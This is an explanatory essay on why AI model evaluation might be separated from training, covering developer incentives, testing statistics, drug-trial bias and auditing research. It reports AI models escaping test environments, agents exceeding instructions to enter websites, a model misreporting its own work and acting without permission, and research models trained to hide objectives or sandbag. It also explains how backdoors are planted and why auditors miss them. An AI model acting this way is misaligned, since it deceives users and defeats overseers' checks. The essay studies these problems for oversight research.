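# Separating AI model training from model evaluation: the incentives of developers and auditors

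## Training, evaluation and the argument for separating them

The companies that train the most capable AI models also run most of the tests of whether those models are safe, and they decide whether to sell the models partly based on those tests. Many researchers and some legislators would like someone else to do the testing. One version of this proposal would also pay outside testers more when they find a problem and give them enough money to search hard.

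The debate is mostly about *frontier* models, which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues define in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The developer is the company that trains such a model and decides whether to release it. Evaluation means testing the trained model to learn what it can do and how it behaves. Evaluators hope to catch flaws, meaning properties that could cause serious harm in use and that the developer either did not intend or did not disclose.

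### From training to release

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September with the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, lists their pretraining data as material from public websites, public and private datasets, and synthetic data produced by other models. A pretrained model can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then reinforces some kinds of answer over others until the model behaves roughly as its developer wants.

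Anthropic starts testing a model before its training ends. It saves snapshots at several points and evaluates a number of them, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because testers can't easily tell whether a model that refuses a dangerous question could have answered it. Staff then compare the results with risk thresholds that the company wrote beforehand. A model crosses one of these thresholds if it could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic concluded, with "some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 does not cross it. Biology experts who worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model gave its help a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts rated it level with a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

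The developer then chooses safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, with identical weights (the numbers learned in training). The public gets Fable, which has filters that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while vetted people and organisations get Mythos, which has looser filters.

Other developers follow much the same order. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, internal teams typically work in two stages. They first test whether the model has a dangerous capability. If it does, they add protections, test those, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or for release.

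Release is therefore only the most visible decision that rests on safety tests. Developers can also stop training because of them. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) after an unreleased model reached external systems during an internal cybersecurity test, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Developers can also limit a release. Anthropic kept an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general availability because its capabilities had grown so much, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Developers also have to decide what their own staff may do with an unreleased model. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that developers increasingly use their most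 capable models to automate their own research, and that some of these models have escaped the test environments meant to contain them.

### Who runs the tests

AI models are mostly evaluated by their developers. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, and used outsiders' findings to inform its risk ratings and launch decision. Some outside help comes from specialist organisations. For instance, SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped build the tasks that measure what the model can do in virology.

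The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, also examine some models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. Both countries belong to a ten-member international network that has published three joint testing exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, so an institute could take part without controlling the exercise. Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no published record of it running a model itself.

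Academics and nonprofits make up the rest. As of late 2025 most of them had only the access an ordinary customer has, though a few now have much more. In March 2026 one staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. By October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's. More such arrangements are coming, since six companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

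One common way to classify these testers is by their contractual relationship with the developer. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, call an evaluation first-party when the developer's own staff do it, second-party when a contractor does it, and third-party when the evaluator has no contract with the developer. They allow for grey areas along the whole spectrum, and many evaluators fall into them. Developers typically share non-public material with outsiders under bespoke contracts, so the evaluators with the deepest access are seldom third parties in the strict sense. Many writers use the term more loosely. The Frontier Model Forum and Charnock and colleagues count any outside organisation as a third party, including one that the developer has invited in. Companies that use the term in announcements probably mean it in this looser sense.

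### Evaluation and audit

An evaluator gives a model questions and tasks. An auditor checks a company's claims or practices and gives an opinion. The literature does not always keep the two terms distinct, partly because Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for measuring organisations as well as models. A researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research who posts on the forum LessWrong as Buck makes a sharper distinction, between generating facts and analysing evidence. METR has done both. It generates facts when it tests models for dangerous capabilities, and it analysed a case made by Anthropic when it reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by AI models. Buck thinks the two jobs may need very different skills, and doubts that the same organisation should do both.

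Audits also vary in breadth. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) contrasts narrow audits of an AI system's properties with broad audits of the governance of the company behind it. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration proposed some of both. Auditors would check whether a system performs as its maker claims and whether the company has an internal reviewer with real power and no direct part in building the system.

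An audit may not separate training from evaluation. If a developer tests its own model and an auditor only reads the resulting report, the search for flaws has still happened inside the company. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that reviewing a developer's methods on paper cannot catch errors that emerge only when someone runs the tests. Some proposals would combine review with testing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes licensed expert bodies, or IVOs, that would review a company's evidence and also conduct or supervise their own tests.

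### Two kinds of separation

People who call for training and evaluation to be separate can mean two quite different things.

One form of separation is organisational, where the people who evaluate a model work for a different organisation from the people who built it. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered it obvious that an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit that developer. They suggested borrowing from independent verification and validation, an established approach in which a structurally separate body does the checking.

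The other is a separation of information, which means that a test's contents and results do not feed back into training. An evaluator asks a few hundred questions to learn how the model would handle millions of others, and the inference fails if the model has already practised on those few hundred. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, warns that systems trained on a test's contents, or even on its format, may score higher than they would on unseen material. It recommends keeping the questions or the answers private.

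The separation of information and the separation of employers can each exist without the other. A developer could keep its test questions from its own training team while still employing both the trainers and the evaluators. An outside evaluator could post its questions on the web, where a developer that gathers text from public sites, as Anthropic does with an automated crawler, might collect them unintentionally.

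Evaluators cannot withhold all their findings from the developer, because the developer cannot fix a flaw it has not heard about. But once the developer has retrained the model in response to a particular test, a better score on that test may mean either that the flaw has gone or only that the model has learned the test. An evaluator needs fresh questions to tell which. The problem is more pressing when evaluators test snapshots during training, because the developer can still act on the results. OpenAI has said that outside groups will be able to assess its models at that stage, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (2026), so using evaluators from outside the company would not by itself keep information about the tests from influencing training.

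### The argument

The case for a separate and well-rewarded evaluator runs as follows.

1. The developer gains from a favourable safety result and bears only part of the harm when a flaw goes unnoticed.
2. A complex model can contain flaws that ordinary testing does not show.
3. So a favourable result from the developer is weak evidence that the model is safe.
4. An outside evaluator whom the developer chooses and pays inherits the developer's motive.
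5. A thorough search is expensive, and an evaluator who earns the same whatever it finds will search too little.

Therefore evaluation needs a separate party that earns a reward for finding flaws and has the funds to look for them.

Premise 1 describes a conflict of interest, in which the person who must judge gains from one verdict over another. Brundage and colleagues have in mind something more ordinary than lying, such as pressure on a safety team to narrow the scope of its tests or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead on time. Premise 2 would hold even for a developer with no such motive, because an honest tester can also miss things.

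Premise 3 follows from the first two. Let *p* be the chance, before any testing, that a model has a serious flaw. Let *m* be the chance that a flawed model passes the developer's tests, and *s* the chance that a sound one does. After a pass, the chance of a flaw is *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*s*). Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 20% and *s* is 95%. If a flawed model passes 30% of the time, a pass cuts the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 7%. If it passes 80% of the time, the chance falls only to about 17%, and the public has learned almost nothing. Both premises raise *m*, because even honest testers miss hidden flaws, and testers with a stake in the result tend to interpret doubtful results in the way that suits them.

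The fourth premise is why the developer can't solve the problem just by hiring an outside evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues observe that frontier companies largely control what outsiders assess, who does it, who pays, and what the public gets to read. The power to choose the evaluator matters as much as the payment, because an evaluator who takes no fee may still want to be invited back.

Premise 5 is about effort. For an evaluator on a fixed fee, each further week of searching adds expense but no income. Searching can also take a lot of work. When METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, their team spent six days on site and, because of the incident's scale, had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

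The first two premises are factual claims, one about the economics of AI companies and the other about the models and the present state of testing. The third is an inference from them. Premises 4 and 5 concern the design of institutions. They rest on facts about how people respond to fees and what a search costs, but the arrangements they describe are choices that a contract or a statute could change. If premise 1 or 2 is false, the developer's own result may be good enough, and the basic case for separation weakens. If both hold but premise 4 or 5 does not, a cheaper remedy might be enough, such as a reputable firm that the developer hires at a flat rate.

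The conclusion requires much more than separation, and people who agree that outside evaluators are needed disagree about whether their pay should depend on what they find. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would bar evaluators who work inside AI companies from accepting any payment that depends on their findings. Longpre and Appel want developers to offer bounties to outside researchers who find flaws in their models.

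## Why a developer gains from a favourable safety result

A developer that finds a serious flaw in its model has to pay for the repair and any delay, and may have to cancel the release, while much of the harm from a flaw it misses falls on other people. Developers therefore have less reason to search for flaws than the public would like, even if everyone who works for them is honest.

### An invented example

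Suppose that a new model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, which would cause $2 billion of harm if the developer released the model with it. The developer's planned tests would catch such a flaw 40% of the time, and another $10 million of testing would raise that to 70%. On average, the extra tests would prevent 0.05 × 0.30 × $2 billion = $30 million of harm, for a net benefit to society of $20 million. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, mainly through lawsuits, the extra tests would save it an average of $3 million, which is less than they cost.

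The tenth is a guess, and the real share must vary a lot from one kind of flaw to another. The result also depends on what the law makes the developer pay, what a delay costs it and what its competitors do:

| Situation | Developer's gain from the extra tests | Developer's cost | Worth it for the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It bears a tenth of the harm | $3 million | $10 million | No |
| Liability raises its share to a half | $15 million | $10 million | Yes |
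| Its share is a half, but the tests delay the launch and it loses $20 million in profit | $15 million | $30 million | No |
| Its share is a half, and all its competitors must run the same tests, so the delay costs it only $2 million | $15 million | $12 million | Yes |

Liability for a third of the harm is enough for the developer to break even on the tests, because a third of $30 million is $10 million. But victims have to show where the harm came from. If they could do that in only one case out of five, a developer that had to pay in full in those cases would still expect to pay only $6 million, and it would skip the tests. Liability also works badly on small companies, because a developer with $500 million can pay for at most a quarter of $2 billion in harm.

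Delay can easily cost a developer more than the tests. But if customers go to a competitor, most of the lost profit goes to the competitor too, and society loses little. Competition therefore makes testing more expensive for the developer than for society. A rule that binds every developer removes much of this cost, because no developer loses customers by testing. Delay can also cost society if people go without a useful model while they wait. In this example, the extra tests are no longer worthwhile for society once that cost exceeds $20 million.

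So far the example has treated repairs as free. Suppose instead that fixing the flaw, or giving up the release, would cost the developer $300 million. The developer bears only a tenth of the $2 billion harm, so it expects to lose $200 million if the flaw gets out. It would be better off not knowing about the flaw, even if somebody else paid for the tests. Society would still be much better off spending $300 million than suffering the full harm. Subsidising the developer's own testing would therefore not be enough in such a case.

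### How testing becomes biased without anyone lying

The easiest way to get a favourable result is to stop testing early. If a flaw appears in one conversation out of 10,000, testers who hold 5,000 conversations with the model have about a 40% chance of seeing it, and testers who hold 12,000 have about a 70% chance. Testers who stop at 5,000 and see nothing can truthfully report that they found no flaw.

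In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That may well be true, but automation helps most with problems that someone has already thought to test for.

Effort matters similarly when evaluators test for dangerous capabilities. Low scores are favourable in these tests, so a tester who tries less hard to bring out the model's full abilities gives the developer a better result.

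Developers also change how they test their models between releases. Companies long used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, to advertise their models. Anthropic ran 489 of the tasks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 on Claude 4, where it also removed a planning tool and turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning. It averaged five attempts for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and five again for Opus 4.7. OpenAI used a subset of 477 tasks. There are innocent reasons for such changes, and averaging more attempts makes a score steadier without raising it. SWE-bench Verified also measures skill, not safety. But a company that sets its method again for each release can choose one that makes its model look good, and a reader comparing two scores can't tell whether it did.

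The developer also decides what to publish. Daily AI Bites' *OpenAI Just Released GPT-4.1 Without a Safety Report* describes how OpenAI launched the model in 2025 without a system card, the document in which a developer usually reports its safety tests. In 2023, OpenAI had called these cards "a key part" of its approach to accountability. It said GPT-4.1 did not need one because it was not a frontier model. That explanation is reasonable for a minor model, but it lets OpenAI decide which of its models are minor. Google had also released several Gemini models without accompanying safety documents.

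Published reports also leave out much of what a reader would need to judge them. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, most of them by developers, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) on each of nine points. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 on the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 on how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Just three reports gave any information on that last point. The omission is not limited to developers, since reports by outside evaluators, including METR and the UK institute, scored zero on it. Four Google DeepMind documents averaged from 0.56 to 1.44 across the nine points, which suggests that the company had no fixed standard for what to disclose. The scores measure only what the reports disclosed, so a low score does not mean the tests were poor.

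Safety test results are often ambiguous, so someone has to interpret them. When Anthropic's three chemistry experts disagreed about how much Mythos 5.1 could help them, the company had to decide what that meant for its risk threshold. There is no sign that it decided wrongly. But a team with a launch date has a reason to prefer a favourable interpretation, and may sincerely come to find it more convincing.

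### What former staff say

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier releases, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He resigned after three and a half years and, on 3 October 2026, published an essay about his resignation in The Atlantic. He wrote that AI companies fall well short of the caution they need and that OpenAI hurries from one release to the next without enough time to be careful, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

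Robinson also criticised OpenAI's habit of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable. He pointed to the breach of systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident fits the invented example quite well, since OpenAI did the testing and another company suffered the intrusion.

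Some readers were unimpressed, including one quoted by 爱范儿 who wanted everybody who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. The request is fair, because people who still hold shares may lose money by criticising the company, while those who have already sold risk nothing. A commentary in Lawfare on earlier departures from OpenAI argued that if people who think AI is deadly serious give up perhaps their best chance to make it safer, they must have concluded that the company has abandoned its commitment to the work. That inference is too strong, because people often leave a job for several reasons at once, and those who leave and write essays are likely to be the most dissatisfied.

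Staff who stay may have reasons to keep quiet. In early October OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three employees for mishandling sensitive information. The press described them as safety researchers. OpenAI had not said what kind of information it was, and Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist until July, objected that everything depends on that.

In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of future, more capable AI. The team received about 1% to 2%, on old hardware, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised by Tech Brew. The team did research and did not run release tests, so the figure can't show that OpenAI tested its models badly. It does suggest that a public promise about safety was not enough to secure the team's computing power.

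### How much sponsorship changes the results of drug trials

None of this evidence shows how large the bias is. Researchers have measured it in medicine, where most trial reports declare who paid, which makes it fairly easy to compare company-funded trials with the rest. The largest synthesis is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues. They searched for papers that had made this comparison for drugs or medical devices, and two people independently selected the papers and extracted the data. The review included 75 papers. Together these covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

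The review reports most of its findings as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means that an outcome was 27% more common among industry-sponsored studies than among the others.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
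| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If half of independently funded studies found that a product worked, for example, a ratio of 1.27 would imply about 64% of sponsored ones.

Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other trials on most standard measures of quality, and sponsored trials did better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). The bias must therefore come from something the usual checklists don't cover. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the reviewers' possible explanations, including how a sponsor frames the question, designs the study, analyses the data and selects which results to report. An auditor who only checks an AI developer's methods against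 a list of good practices could easily miss the same sources of bias.

Companies might also mainly sponsor trials of products they have good reason to believe in, which would justify some of the extra favourable results. That can't be the whole explanation, because sponsored studies were also more likely to have conclusions that didn't match their results. Studies of statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs, give further reason to suspect bias. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reports that every company-sponsored study found the company's own statin to be good value compared with the alternatives, including competing statins, and it is hard to see how all these findings could be correct.

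Readers of drug trials often can't find out what the sponsor did. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* covers 192 trials that compared statins with other drugs. Of these, 95 declared industry funding, but only 20 of the 95 explained the sponsor's role. In 19 of those 20, the sponsor had supplied the drug, analysed data or helped to write the paper.

The Cochrane review includes no papers published after 2015, but the pattern has lasted. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examines 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Researchers may cite successes more often than failures, so both percentages are probably higher for these highly cited trials than for ordinary ones. Publishing the full trial protocol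 made no clear difference. The results favoured the sponsor in 90% of trials with a published full protocol and 84% of the rest.

AI safety tests resemble the search for a drug's harms more than the search for its benefits, and the evidence on bias is by far the weakest for harms. It comes from four papers, Lundh and colleagues rated its quality as very low, and the confidence interval includes a large bias in either direction. The bias in AI may be larger, because regulators can demand drug companies' data while AI developers mostly choose their own tests, but nobody has measured it.

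A bias of the size found in medicine would weaken a favourable result without making it worthless. In the earlier illustration, a pass cut the chance of a serious flaw from 20% to about 7%. If the developer's stake made a flawed model 1.27 times as likely to pass, a pass would still cut the chance from 20% to about 9%. So if a developer's result is weak evidence, either the bias must be much larger than in drug trials or the tests must miss many flaws for other reasons.

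### Reputation and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Many people doubt that developers have much of a conflict of interest, because a serious failure could drive away customers and bring in regulators. On this view, a sensible company would want to know about flaws first.

This is partly right. Suppose, in the invented example, that a public failure would cost the developer $500 million in lost business, on top of its tenth of the harm. The extra tests are then worth another 0.05 × 0.30 × $500 million = $7.5 million to the developer. Its total gain rises to $10.5 million, which just covers the cost of the tests. But the developer loses that business only if people find out that its model was to blame. If there is an even chance of that, the total gain falls to $6.75 million and the developer skips the tests again.

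The best real example of a developer acting on an unfavourable safety result is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to drop GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company's researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without human help, but it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

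This is evidence against the strong version of the argument, that a developer's own tests can never be trusted to stop a release. OpenAI's employees found the problem, told their managers and won, although the model was close to launch and better than what the company was selling. Safety researchers inside a company don't always share its commercial interests. They may care most about safety, and finding a serious flaw can help their careers.

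However, OpenAI probably lost little by shelving this model. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more GPT-6 models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). It therefore had new products to sell, and it expected its next models to be more capable still. A company whose only competitive model had failed the same tests would have faced a much harder choice.

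The timing also made delay more attractive. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined calls for a slowdown, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. With so much attention on OpenAI, a release that went wrong would have done far more damage than usual, and holding one back earned the company some credit. OpenAI's concern may still have been sincere, but its decision is a poor guide to what a developer would do when few people are watching.

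It is also a single decision, which Zeff calls rare. Outsiders hear about a flaw when a developer announces it or when something goes wrong, but not about flaws the tests missed or borderline results the company accepted, so they can't work out how often internal testing succeeds. Robinson published his criticism of the same company five days after the announcement. The two are compatible, because a developer can stop one model that has clearly got worse and still rush the testing of others.

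OpenAI's incentive to find a flaw probably also depended on the kind of flaw. Customers quickly notice when an assistant misreports its own work or acts without permission, and they know which company made it. OpenAI therefore had a strong commercial reason, apart from safety, to catch these faults. It would have had much less reason to look for a flaw that helped one user in several million build a weapon, because most of the victims would not be customers and might never learn that a model was involved.

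## Flaws that ordinary testing does not reach

Even a tester with no stake in the result would struggle to find a flaw that helps one user in several million build a weapon. Tests cover a tiny part of what people will do with a model, so they easily miss rare failures. They can also miss a flaw that appears only in response to a secret trigger, or a learned objective that does not show in the model's answers when testers ask about it.

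### Rare failures and the rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each use, independently of other uses. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. An evaluator who has seen no failures can look for the value of *p* at which such a run would have only a 5% chance, the usual cut-off. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* tests without a failure, the evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

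A model can pass all of 10,000 tests and still fail in 3 of every 10,000 uses. If people use it 100 million times a day, that is 30,000 failures a day.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures a day at 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

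The rule gives only the highest rate that the tests can't rule out, so the true rate may be far lower, or zero. But to rule out more than one failure a day, an evaluator would have to run as many tests as customers have conversations in three days.

Real use also departs from the rule's assumptions, mostly in ways that make a clean run less reassuring. The tests should be a random sample of real use, but they almost never are. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) compared real use with transcripts from Petri, a program that audits models automatically. The transcripts averaged 4.6% on the paper's measure of realism, and 32.8% when Petri had real codebases, tool definitions and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). The model cheated on its tasks about as often either way,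 so an unrealistic test does not always give the wrong answer.

A bigger problem is a kind of use that the tests leave out. Suppose a model has 100 million conversations a day, one in 1,000 is of this kind, and the model fails in a tenth of those. It will then fail 10,000 times a day, however many tests it has passed.

Tests also tend to resemble each other. If an evaluator writes 100 scenarios and rewords each of them 100 times, and the model treats all the rewordings alike, the evaluator has in effect run 100 tests, not 10,000. The failure rate could then be as high as 3%, or three million failures a day. The rate may also rise after release, because someone who finds a way to make a model misbehave can repeat it and tell other people.

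Suppose good testers can write prompts on which a certain failure is 1,000 times as common as in ordinary use. If they run 10,000 of these without a failure, the rate in ordinary use is probably below 3 in 10 million, or 30 failures a day. That is a good reason to pay for skilled testers, not just more tests. But the testers have to know roughly where to look, and nobody can measure that factor of 1,000 for a failure that nobody has seen.

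### Planted triggers

Random tests are even less useful against someone who has hidden a flaw on purpose. A backdoor is a mechanism that lets anyone who knows a secret change a model's output, while the model behaves normally for everyone else. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company could build the model so that a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, guarantees approval. It could then sell these changes to applicants. The bank would test the model on ordinary applications and find nothing wrong, because the changes almost never occur by chance.

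Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable in a much stronger sense. One of their theorems concerns evaluators with black-box access, who can only send inputs and read outputs. It applies to any procedure for training a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. The backdoor works like a digital signature, which a program can easily check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, no feasible amount of computing will find even one input on which the backdoored and clean models differ. Reading the model's code would not help with that search, although a reader might notice the signature check.

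The other main theorem concerns white-box access, where the evaluator can examine the whole model. It covers far fewer models, only networks with a single hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed during training. A dishonest trainer can follow the agreed method on the agreed data and tamper only with those random weights. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient method can tell the tampered network from a clean one, even if the evaluator has all the weights and training data. The same paper has a similar result for another kind of small network, under a different assumption.

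Neither theorem shows that any existing language model has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoor could survive the repeated weight adjustments developers make when training a language model. Their signature-based backdoor can survive further training, but they did not try to hide it from someone who examines the model's internals. Nobody has proved that a backdoor in a frontier model could escape detection by an evaluator with full access.

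A more encouraging result for defenders applies to attackers who can only tamper with the labels on training examples. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) observed that training a model to recognise a trigger is a way of learning the trigger. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it by running the same training. A trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn this way is also too hard for the model to learn. Kaneko tried this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

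However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which an evaluator usually gets from a lucky attack or from an investigation after something has gone wrong. Kaneko's result also doesn't cover an attacker who can write to the weights directly or choose the random numbers used in training. An insider who controls the training run is therefore harder to defend against than an outsider who has slipped bad examples into the data.

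Undetectable backdoors support the claim that a clean test is weak evidence, but they give little support to the proposal to reward evaluators, because a bigger reward doesn't make an infeasible search feasible. An evaluator would do better to supervise the training. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways for a trainer to prove that it ran the agreed procedure with honest random numbers. These methods are much harder to apply when the trainer also supplies the expertise, as a frontier developer does. The developer's conflict of interest also matters less here, since a company has little to gain from a backdoor that a rogue employee or a foreign government has put in its product, and would normally want to find it.

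### Auditing games

A model may also have learned an objective that nobody wanted. Researchers use auditing games to study whether evaluators could find such an objective. In these games, one team trains a model with a known flaw, and other people look for the flaw without knowing what it is.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a game of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They used documents describing a behaviour to teach a model to seek high training scores by exploiting errors in the scoring, then trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues. But the game included no sound models, so a team could not lose by wrongly calling a sound model flawed.

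The UK AI Security Institute changed this in a game about sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes how one team of three or four people prepared five models. Two sandbagged on some tests but did well when the prompt contained a password, which proved they still had the skill. The other three did their best, but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might make an auditor suspicious. A second team of the same size had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

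In both phases, the auditors classified fewer of the five models correctly than the 2.5 they would have averaged by tossing a coin for each. In the first phase they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internals. They got one model right, wrongly flagging all three that were not sandbagging and missing one of the two that were. In the second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models, and they got two right.

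Reading transcripts misled the auditors most, because odd habits in models that weren't sandbagging looked like signs of sandbagging. Detectors that looked for deception in a model's internal activity worked better and correctly flagged one sandbagging model. But they also flagged models that weren't sandbagging, and the auditors couldn't tell which flags to trust.

Training was the most useful method. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train away any possible sandbagging before they measure what a model can do, even if they have detected none. This looks like good advice for tests with clear correct answers. It is less useful for open-ended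 tasks, and outside evaluators can follow it only if they are allowed to train the model.

The game involved one team of auditors and ten models, including five from a practice round, so its results don't show how often auditors would catch sandbagging in general. Taylor and colleagues also trained the models directly to sandbag. That may have made the sandbagging harder to find than if it had arisen by accident, because the models did not have to reason about it in writing. But a model that underperforms for reasons of its own might resist the training that worked well here.

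### Automated auditors

People can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so researchers have started to use AI agents as auditors. Anthropic introduced several in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* and tried them on the model from the 2025 game. Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger set of targets by training 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was to subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was to give Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. The researchers made four versions for each behaviour, using different training methods, and trained every model not to admit its behaviour.

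The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus Petri's audit transcripts and summaries | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus many varied openings that the target had to continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
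| Chat, plus many samples in which the target wrote the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many varied pieces of plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus changes to the target's internals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools in the table need no access to the model's internals. All three had help from another model that wrote a wide variety of prompts. Without that help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them or used them badly.

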